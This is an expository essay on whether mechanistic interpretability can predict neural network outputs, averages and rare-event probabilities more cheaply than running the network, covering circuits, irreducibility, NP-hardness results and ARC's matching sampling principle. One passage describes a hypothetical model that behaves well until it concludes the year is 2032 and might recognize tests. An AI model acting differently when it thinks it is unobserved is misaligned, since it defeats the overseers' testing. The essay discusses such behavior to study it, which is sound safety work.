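# Whether mechanistic interpretability can predict neural network behavior more cheaply than running the network

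## What it means to predict a network more cheaply than running it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behavior by finding the internal components that matter to it and working out what they do. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where people hope that knowing how a system works will let them predict what it will do. For that, an explanation has to predict future outputs rather than only describe past ones. Making the prediction also has to take less work than running the network, because a run gives the exact answer.

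Running a network can teach us only so much about it, because a finite set of tests cannot cover every circumstance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and describes accurate prediction in new situations as "arguably impossible" without an understanding of model internals. That seems too strong, since small models are already used to guess the outputs of large ones without such understanding.

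### Networks, forward passes and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, and they then stay fixed while the inputs change. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The intermediate numbers are the activations, and they differ from input to input. The plainest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of nothing else. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write an MLP with L hidden layers as

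$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\phi_L\left(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi_1\left(W^{(1)}x\right)\cdots\right)$$

where the W's are the weight matrices, θ stands for all the weights together, and each φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

Evaluating this formula for one input is called a forward pass. The usual measure of the computation involved is the FLOP, a single floating-point arithmetic operation. A pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about two FLOPs per weight. An MLP with four hidden layers of width 256 has five 256 × 256 weight matrices, or 327,680 weights, so a pass takes about 655,000 FLOPs.

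Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token they write takes another forward pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the same rule of two FLOPs per active weight per token, and adds a term for attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The rule counts only active weights because many large models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which NVIDIA lists 104 billion as active. Excluding attention, each token therefore takes about 208 billion FLOPs, and a 1,000-token answer takes about 208 trillion, not counting the prompt.

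Explanations of language models often describe a circuit, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines as a sparse subset of a model's components or connections that, when preserved, recovers a substantial share of the full model's performance on a task. One much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Alice and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the next word should be "Alice". It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Some of these heads respond to the repeated name by reducing later heads' attention to it, and the later heads copy the other name to the output. Researchers test the circuit by ablation, replacing the activity of the heads outside it, for example with averages over many prompts, to see whether the model still gives the same answer.

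That definition doesn't require a circuit to take little compute to run. The GPT-2 circuit keeps all of the model's MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in its transformer blocks. By a rough count, a stripped-down model with those MLP layers and only the circuit's 26 attention heads would still need over 70% of the original arithmetic in those blocks.

### Three prediction tasks

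The simplest thing to predict is the network's output on a single input. Running the network takes one forward pass, or one per token for a written answer, so a shortcut has to produce the right output with less computation than that. This is a demanding standard, and some processes allow no shortcut at all, a property computer scientists call computational irreducibility.

A small model can guess a large model's individual outputs with less compute than running the large model, without any interpretability. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generation about three times faster. The large model still does its arithmetic on every token, but it moves its weights out of memory less often, which is the slow step during generation. Researchers who propose a circuit as a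 low-compute predictor of single outputs should compare it with a small model trained to imitate the large one.

Often nobody cares about one input in particular. A developer may want to know how often a model gives bad medical advice, which is an average over a distribution of inputs, meaning a specification of which inputs occur and how frequently. The standard method is sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method: draw N inputs at random, run the network on each and average the results. If a single output has variance σ², the errors of independent runs partly cancel, and

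$$\text{mean squared error} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Suppose the true rate of bad advice is 10%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), here 0.09, so an estimate from 10,000 runs has a mean squared error of 0.000009 and a typical error of 0.3 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many runs. For a given p and number of runs, the error doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or the complexity of the network, which is why sampling is such a strong baseline. The network's size affects only the computation needed for each run. For an MLP of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues report that reaching a mean squared error of about ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε², since it requires roughly 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each.

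An average leaves room for a shortcut that a single output does not, because estimating the average by running the network takes thousands of passes. Wu and colleagues compare this to estimating a definite integral by evaluating the function at random points, which is far slower than using a formula for the integral when one exists.

Sampling is much worse at estimating the probabilities of rare events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem as estimating how often a model's output has some property when that probability is too small for random sampling to measure. If an event has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in N runs is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). A million runs would therefore miss a one-in-a-billion event 99.9% of the time, and a billion runs would miss it 37% of the time. If the event never occurs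 in N runs, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a million runs without a failure give an upper bound of three in a million. Users query models billions of times a day, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) notes, and at a billion queries, a failure rate of three in a million would produce 3,000 failures daily.

Mean squared error is also a misleading score for rare events. Always answering "zero" gives a squared error of p², which for the one-in-a-billion event is a thousand times smaller than the error of sampling with a million runs. The relevant measure is the error relative to p, which is about 1/√(Np) for sampling with N runs. Estimating p to within 10% therefore takes about 100/p runs, or 100 billion in this example.

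Knowledge of a network's structure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10^−18, so sampling would need around 10^18 runs to find the catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately would take at least 3 million runs, since a million runs would show each condition only about once. A hundred times as many would give decent estimates and still be a tiny fraction of 10^18. But multiplying the three estimates gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The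 estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for independence, which has to come from inside the network.

The rare-event task also includes inputs that testers cannot easily produce. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the documents they feed it, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and recognize the test. Importance sampling is another alternative to looking inside the network. It draws inputs from a different distribution, on which the event is more common, then corrects for the change. It is a stronger baseline than plain sampling, and a fair comparison has to include it.

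### Finding, storing and applying an explanation

An explanation of a network takes resources to find, to store and to use for each prediction. Finding it takes computing and, for most current methods, a lot of skilled labor; Barez and colleagues list researcher time, experimental complexity and slower iteration alongside compute.

Call the cost of finding the explanation F, the cost of applying it once a, and the cost of one run r. After k uses, the explanation has cost F + ka and running the network would have cost kr. The two are equal at

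$$k = \frac{F}{r-a}.$$

Suppose finding the explanation takes as much compute as a million runs of the network, and applying it takes a hundredth of a run. Then the break-even point k is 1,000,000/0.99, or about 1.01 million uses. Reducing the compute per use even further hardly changes k, because F already makes up nearly all of the total. Increasing it to half a run per use raises k to 2 million, and increasing it to nine tenths raises k to 10 million. At a full run or more per use, the explanation never breaks even.

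A million uses is few for a popular model but very many for a research team. The calculation also depends on the task, because one use can replace a single run or a whole batch. The table keeps F at a million runs and assumes that applying the explanation always takes a hundredth of the compute it replaces, with equal accuracy. This assumption is generous, because an explanation good enough for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

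| What one use predicts | Runs it replaces | Uses needed to repay F |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 1 | about 1.01 million |
| An average, to the accuracy of 10,000 samples | 10,000 | about 101 |
| The probability of a one-in-a-billion event, to within 10% | 100 billion | 1 |

On cost alone, then, single outputs are the least promising place to look for savings and rare events the most promising.

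An explanation's size has to be limited, because a table listing the network's output for every possible input would take very little compute to consult but would be impossibly large to store. The Alignment Research Center therefore limits an explanation to roughly the size of the network itself, and expects that it may be just as incomprehensible to people. Even an explanation of that size can be too long for predicting a single output. Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its weights on a given token, so reading an explanation as long as the full list of weights would take more work than the forward pass it was meant to replace. For an average over millions of inputs, reading the explanation once takes trivial work compared with running the network on all of them.

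The formula also depends on the network staying the same for at least k uses. Developers often retrain and replace models, and an explanation of the old weights may not hold for the new ones. If the network changes before the kth use, the explanation will have taken more work than it saved, unless much of it carries over.

### Forecasts and fitted explanations

A forecast is a prediction that is made before the output is known and could turn out wrong. A fitted explanation is chosen because it matches outputs that are already known. The same circuit diagram can be either, depending on when its author committed to it and on what evidence.

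Fitting a network's observed behavior is weak evidence for an explanation, because many explanations can fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits replicated the same behavior, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. These explanations match on the data used to find them but may differ on other data. Some researchers make prediction part of the field's definition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a valid mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable, meaning that it yields testable predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for predictable effects when researchers intervene on the model, and for clear criteria of success or failure.

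Researchers can separate the two by freezing the explanation, drawing new inputs, recording the explanation's predictions, and only then running the network. The order matters even for averages, because otherwise an "explanation" of a network's average output could be that number itself, which is short, quick to use and perfectly accurate. The Alignment Research Center rules this out in its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a suitable explanation lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute. In that setup, the network also takes a randomly chosen context as input, and a single explanation has to work for whichever context is drawn. Listing the average output for every context would exceed the limit on the explanation's length.

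Testing on new inputs is not enough if most of them are easy. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored circuits for the GPT-2 two-name task separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The circuits, one found by hand and the others by automated search, matched the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right. They matched only 11.4–41.7% of its errors, less than the 50% expected from picking one of the two names at random.

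An overall score would not have shown this. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts the model made 225 errors, so a rule that always picks the correct name, using no knowledge of the network, would match it more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also searched for heads to add to the hand-made circuit, and tested the larger circuit on those 26,000 prompts, which they had not used in the search. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, a gain of about 137 prompts, and agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, a loss of about 106. The overall score barely changed, but the larger circuit is far better at predicting when GPT-2 will make an error.

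Even that forecast covers only sentences built from the same templates. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which explanations looked faithful on the data used to discover them but failed to generalize. In one case, paraphrasing the prompts that defined a behavior led an automated method to find a markedly different circuit.

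## Limits on shortcuts: irreducible computation and worst-case hardness

If predicting a network's behavior always took as much computation as running it, no interpretability method could provide a shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued for something close to this, and computer scientists have proved that several related problems are hard. None of the proofs concerns the kind of network that ordinary training produces, so it is unclear how far they apply to such networks.

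### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that a fixed rule updates again and again. In Wolfram's favorite example, rule 30, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next color depends on its own color q, its left neighbor p and its right neighbor r:

$$\text{new cell} = p \ \text{XOR}\ (q \ \text{OR}\ r)$$

The new cell is black if p is black or if at least one of q and r is black, but not if both of these hold. From a single black cell, this rule produces a triangle that has some regular stripes on its left side and looks random almost everywhere else, including in the column directly below the starting cell.

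Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), describes a process as computationally irreducible when predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the process itself. Finding the nth cell of rule 30's center column by running the rule takes about n² cell updates. Replacing the OR in rule 30's formula with XOR gives rule 150, which does have a shortcut. In the column next to its center, the color at step n depends only on whether the binary form of n ends in an odd or even number of zeros. For the billionth step, that means checking 30 binary digits instead of performing about 10^18 cell updates. Similarly, an MLP without its nonlinear parts would have a shortcut, because all its weight matrices could be multiplied in advance into a single matrix that replaces every layer.

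A pattern can look random and still have a computational shortcut. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, gives the example of the powers of 3 written in base 6. A cellular automaton generates their digits row by row in a pattern that looks complicated, but repeated squaring computes the nth power in about log n multiplications. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30 or proved that none exists.

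Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the center column of Rule 30, one of which is whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. The *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an independent project on the problem, still listed all three as open in October 2026. Even if it does take that many, a large saving over n² steps would be possible, since n is a billion times smaller than n² for the billionth cell. Wolfram expects that known regularities in the pattern can reduce the number of steps below n².

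### Wolfram's argument about neural networks

Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* extends the idea to trained networks. The evidence comes from toy learning systems called rule arrays, grids in which each position applies one of two simple rules. Training repeatedly switches the rule at one random position and keeps each change unless it makes the result worse. Wolfram trained some arrays to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps, and used 50,000 attempted changes to train others to approximate a simple numerical function. Different training runs reached different solutions, and Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in most of them.

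Wolfram concludes that training finds complicated behavior that happens to fit the goal, and that there is usually no general explanation of how a trained network works. On this view, a network restricted to understandable computation would lose much of its power.

These experiments are weak evidence about the least computation needed to predict the arrays, because they only show that a person looking at pictures of the arrays cannot see how they work. Someone looking at the base-6 digits of powers of 3 might not see the shortcut either. The 50-step task doesn't require anything irreducible, since Wolfram notes that a single well-placed use of the second rule solves it, though training tends to find messier solutions.

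But Wolfram also holds that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", features that are predictable even though the whole system is not. A gas behaves smoothly although its molecules move in complicated ways, and he expects the aggregate behavior of large networks to show similar regularities. He leaves open whether those regularities will involve anything people care about.

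### The time hierarchy theorem

Rule 30 is only conjectured to be irreducible, but some functions provably have no large shortcut. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem. The modern version of the theorem is that if g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n), then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time g(n) but not in time f(n), where n is the length of the input. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n².

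The proof constructs such a problem. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program P, runs P on that text for up to g(n) steps, and outputs the opposite of P's answer. Suppose a faster program Q computes the same function as D. When D runs on the text of Q, padded with comments if necessary so that D has time to finish, it outputs the opposite of Q's answer, so Q cannot compute the same function as D. The logarithm accounts for the extra work of simulating one program inside another.

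D is constructed so that no faster program can compute it, and nobody trains a network for that purpose. The theorem also concerns a single program that handles inputs of every length, whereas interpretability researchers can write a separate explanation for each network. A related theorem about circuits of logic gates addresses this second limitation. It shows that some functions computable with a given number of gates cannot be computed with far fewer, even by a circuit designed for that one function. ReLU units can imitate logic gates, so some networks compute functions that no much smaller logic circuit can compute, but this too proves only that such networks exist.

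There is also no proof that the usual way of running a network is the fastest. Passing n inputs through a layer of width n means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a matrix multiplication algorithm with an exponent of at most 9/4, or roughly n^2.25 steps for very large n. So in principle, computing exact outputs for a batch can take much less arithmetic than separate forward passes, without any understanding of the network. However, the theoretically fastest matrix algorithms tend to save time only on matrices larger than anyone uses.

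### Checking every possible input

A safety engineer may want to know whether any input can make a network produce a dangerous output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked quickly given the right evidence. Here the evidence is the dangerous input, and checking it takes one forward pass. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* do not include a proof either way.

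Katz and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z". They turn each clause into a small piece of network. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the clause's three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the piece computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),$$

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results. With m clauses, the sum equals m only when every clause is satisfied, so asking whether any input produces the output m is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

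Inputs to a real network can also be fractions. Katz and colleagues add a component to exclude them, but as printed it would accept an input of 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero for every variable restores the proof, because for x between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

This construction affects the three prediction tasks differently. Computing a single output still takes one forward pass. If the inputs are random 0s and 1s, sampling 2,500 runs estimates the probability that the network outputs m with a typical error of at most one percentage point, however hard the formula is. But if the formula has 100 variables and exactly one solution, that probability is 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. A method guaranteed to estimate such probabilities to within a factor of two would have to return zero when the formula has no solution and a positive number otherwise, so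 it would solve 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, no fast method can estimate rare-event probabilities this accurately for every network.

Trained networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verification algorithm on 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a naive search might have to consider 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Their algorithm splits a ReLU into these two cases only when it has to, and many ReLUs never needed splitting. They used it to prove, for instance, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

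Current verifiers do not scale to a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify GPT-2 and other small language models one layer at a time. They study replacement networks such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. For each layer, they bound the largest error that a replacement makes across reworded versions of a sentence. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with the verifier in mind lowered the certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

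### Finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is NP-complete to decide whether an MLP contains a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the full network on a given input. Finding such a circuit remains hard when the network is shallow, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

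To forecast behavior, a circuit must also match the network on new inputs. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small circuit that matches on every possible input belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit of this kind can require searching through all the inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for an easier version of the problem, which is to find a circuit that reproduces one output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. A simple way is to delete neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. The circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, an automated method that removes components when doing so has little effect, is suited to finding such circuits. This could explain why automatically discovered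 circuits so often fail on inputs outside the data used to find them.

The work also tightens a result from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) by showing that finding the smallest set of input features that determines an MLP's output is hard even with one hidden layer.

These results concern F in the break-even formula, the computation needed to find an explanation. They set no minimum on the computation a circuit needs once someone has found it, perhaps by luck, human insight or training the network to be easier to analyze. Checking an explanation can also be feasible when the scope of the check is narrow. *Certified Circuits* describes work by Hadad and colleagues (2026) that uses network verification to certify that a given circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input.

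### Unpredictable outputs with a predictable average

Even if every run of a network were irreducible, its average output could still be easy to predict. For example, the weights of a ReLU network could encode a pseudorandom function and its secret key. The function takes an input and the key and returns a bit. Anyone with the key can compute the bit quickly, but without the key no feasible algorithm can distinguish the outputs from fair coin flips, so about half of them are 1. Cryptographers build such functions from ciphers like AES, whose security they trust but have not proved.

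An observer who sees only earlier outputs will guess the next one correctly about half the time. A researcher who can read the weights has the key and can compute any output, but the only known way to do so is to carry out essentially every step of the cipher.

The average must nevertheless be very close to one half. If it were 0.501, ten million outputs would contain about 10,000 more ones than the five million expected from fair coin flips, over six times the typical fluctuation. Counting the ones would then distinguish the function from coin flips, which contradicts the definition. The same argument rules out any other bias large enough to detect.

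For a truly random function of 128-bit inputs, the average over all inputs typically differs from one half by about 2^−65, or 3 × 10^−20. Answering "one half" without running the function is therefore more accurate than sampling with any feasible number of runs. There may be no way to find the remaining deviation without evaluating the function on practically every input.

Rule 30 has a similar property, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. The rule XORs the left neighbor with a function of the other two cells, so a cell's value after n steps equals the starting cell n places to its left, XORed with some function of other starting cells. If the starting cells are independent fair coin flips, the result is black with probability exactly one half, however complicated that function is. This proof uses the structure of the rule and requires no runs, while estimating the probability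 from 10,000 random starting rows would leave a typical error of half a percentage point.

It does not settle what happens when Rule 30 starts from the single black cell. Wolfram reports 500,025,038 black cells in the first billion steps of the center column, which is within the range expected from coin flips. Whether the proportion converges to one half is another of the unanswered prize questions. An average over many inputs can be easier to analyze than the long-run behavior of one input.

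### Do trained networks inherit the hardness?

The 3-SAT networks and the pseudorandom network are built by hand, and training would have trouble producing the pseudorandom one. Training on examples is a feasible algorithm, so if it could produce a network that predicted a pseudorandom function's outputs on new inputs without access to the key, it would break the function. This is consistent with Wolfram's experience with rule 30, where attempts to train a neural network to compute the center column with less work failed.

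This removes one source of hard-to-predict networks, but not all of them. A language model can learn to follow a procedure step by step, including an irreducible one. If a model reliably wrote out rule 30 row by row, predicting its final answer would be as hard as predicting rule 30. But the model itself would not have to be irreducible, because predicting its answer might still take far less computation than running it. Kimi K3 uses about 208 billion FLOPs per token, while updating one cell of rule 30 takes two logical operations. If the model wrote one cell per token, a researcher who knew it was executing rule 30 correctly could run the rule directly with about a hundred-billionth of the arithmetic.

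Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They cite conflicting results from different search methods and circuits that turn out to be unfaithful. Poor search methods could produce the same results on networks with good circuits, so this evidence does not establish that the difficulty lies in the networks themselves. It does give reason to doubt that such helpful structure will appear without effort. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, even tiny MLPs trained on logic gates had so many candidate circuits that the search had to exclude the less sparse ones.

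### What theory leaves open for each task

No theorem shows that a trained network's forward pass is irreducible for single outputs, or that a shortcut must exist. Distilled and draft models already predict many individual outputs with less computation than the full network. It is still unknown how much computation the other outputs need, and whether knowledge of the network's internals would reduce it.

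Theory leaves the most room for shortcuts in estimating a network's average output over many inputs. Computing the exact average is hard in the worst case, because for a 3-SAT network it amounts to counting solutions, but a useful estimate only has to be more accurate than sampling with the same compute. The averages for the pseudorandom function and rule 30 are easy to compute because a simple argument covers all their inputs at once. Nobody knows whether such an argument exists for every network whose average matters, though the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence principle is, roughly, the conjecture that regularities very unlikely to arise by chance have explanations.

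The barrier is clearest for rare events, because a fast method for estimating their probabilities with guaranteed relative accuracy on all networks would imply P = NP. This does not rule out fast methods that work on most trained networks, or that give reasonable estimates without a guarantee. Sampling does no better on the hard cases, so a mechanistic estimate could be as accurate as sampling on such a network and still fail to reveal that a dangerous input exists.

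## The conjecture that explanations can match random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, is far more optimistic than Wolfram. It conjectures that every network has an explanation from which one can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as by random sampling, with about the same amount of computation. The idea comes from how mathematicians estimate answers to questions they cannot settle by proof.

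### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians came to believe, without a proof, that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use this belief to illustrate a general style of reasoning. A number close to x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x. Without any information about how the primality of x affects that of x + 2, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities, which gives 1/(ln x)². Added up over all x, these probabilities grow without limit, so the pairs should never run out. The general rule is to start from

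$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

and to revise the guess if someone points out a connection between X and Y. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence.

Revision can change a prediction a great deal. The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes the corrections are smaller. Summing 1/(ln x)² for x up to a billion predicts about 2.59 million pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. x + 2 is also a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the chance by a quarter. Similar corrections for all the larger primes bring the overall factor to 1.32 and the prediction to about 3,425,300, compared with a true count of 3,424,506.

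A partial explanation can make an estimate worse. Someone who noticed only the doubling would predict 5.19 million pairs, which is further from the truth than the original guess. Christiano and colleagues expect even a good estimator to have this problem sometimes. They also list six properties that a program for weighing such arguments should have, including that it ignores irrelevant ones. In 2022 they knew of no program with all six.

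The Alignment Research Center (ARC) prefers this kind of reasoning to proof because a proof about a network has to bound every way in which the network's parts might interact, including interactions that hardly affect its behavior. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this is unworkable for large networks, since it is very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. ARC instead assumes that there is none until an explanation identifies some. The drawback is that users get no warning when an explanation has missed something important, as with the argument about consecutive primes, which gives a false conclusion a probability of 1.

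The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is confident that the missing structure can always be pointed out because it relies on the no-coincidence principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to this principle, if an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of the digits of π. If 11% were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, though perhaps not a proof. A trained network performs far better than one with random weights, so it is also very unlikely to have arisen by chance. ARC infers that something about the weights must account for the network's performance, and that an explanation can state what it is.

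### The principle in full

The matching sampling principle concerns a network M with weights θ, whose input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. For example, c might be a medical question and x the random choices a language model makes while writing its answer. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

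- G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time for one run of the network.
- G is at least as accurate as sampling, on average over random contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

- G is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

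If ε is 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its mean squared error must be no larger than that of 10,000 random samples.

An explanation can't just list the answers for every context c, since even a 100-bit context allows 2^100 different averages. The accuracy condition covers only random contexts because some contexts may be impossible to prepare for. For example, if c were a program that the network runs on x, an explanation written in advance would have to explain every possible program. The condition therefore allows large errors in a few contexts, and those could be the dangerous ones.

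The explanation is meant for an algorithm rather than a person to read. Paul Christiano has described the goal for a network with a trillion parameters as a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. ARC wants the explanation to be no larger than the network so that a training process could update both with similar amounts of compute. It also argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its own size.

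Matching sampling would not by itself reduce the computation needed for prediction. In the break-even formula k = F/(r − a), an explanation that takes as much work to apply as the runs it replaces has a = r, so it never makes up for the work of finding it. The accuracy condition is also weak for rare events. An estimator that always answered "zero" would satisfy it for any event with probability below about ε². ARC's hopes depend on the further expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

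### Two examples of useful structure

In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions, estimating the probability of each condition separately takes millions of runs instead of about 10^18. The explanation supplies two facts: the program for detecting catastrophes checks for all three conditions at once, and the conditions are independent for this network and its inputs. But under the presumption of independence, an estimator would multiply the three probabilities even if the explanation didn't include whether the conditions were related. If the explanation missed a positive correlation, the system would then look safer than it is.

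The other example is a circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1. A simple calculation that treats the inputs to each gate as independent predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the output depended on all 100 bits in a random-looking way, a deviation this large would be extremely unlikely, so there should be a reason for it.

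One possible reason is that several gates use the same input. For instance, "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true for one in eight random inputs, but treating the two halves as independent gives one in sixteen. An explanation that includes the shared x₂ lets us correct the estimate without running the circuit.

The other possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Those bits have 1,024 combinations, and perhaps 502 of them happen to give a 1. That is 10 short of an even split, which needs no explanation because 1,024 coin flips typically miss an even split by about 16. The explanation only has to identify the 10 bits that matter. The estimator can then try the combinations, counting each untried one as half a 1. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, treating the 1,024 outputs as coin flips.

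| Runs | Random sampling | Estimator with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

With 512 runs, the explanation only halves the typical error. Because of cases like this, the Alignment Research Center conjectures only that explanations can match random sampling in general. When the answer depends on many effectively random details, there may be little alternative to computing them.

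### One estimator for every program

The principle also applies when the "architecture" is a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any program. The weights θ are then the text of a program, which ARC stops after a million steps. An estimator for this case would work for every architecture, because any network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its list of weights.

In a bolder version of the conjecture, the estimator gets no explanation, and the random context is the program itself. A random program usually has little structure, so a rough guess is often accurate enough. But the error has to shrink toward zero as the estimator gets more time, so the estimator must eventually be right about every program, including highly structured ones. ARC thinks such an estimator would probably have to search for structure systematically, in effect finding its own explanations.

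ARC has solved only much narrower cases. Wu and colleagues proved that an estimator can match sampling on wide MLPs with random weights, where no explanation is necessary.

### What "mechanistic" means

The principle depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Without the "mechanistic" condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle with an empty explanation. Hilton has presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, tied to practical value, but it cannot serve as one until someone defines "mechanistic" precisely.

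The working rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer, is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. This applies to the network's components as well as its outputs. Suppose an explanation gives a network's average output as 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Random sampling would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the 100 ones and use 0 for every other input, for an estimate of 100/2^n with n-bit inputs. If the network always returns 1, the sampling estimate is right and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as possible. ARC responds that a network that always returns 1 has a short explanation, which the estimator should have received.

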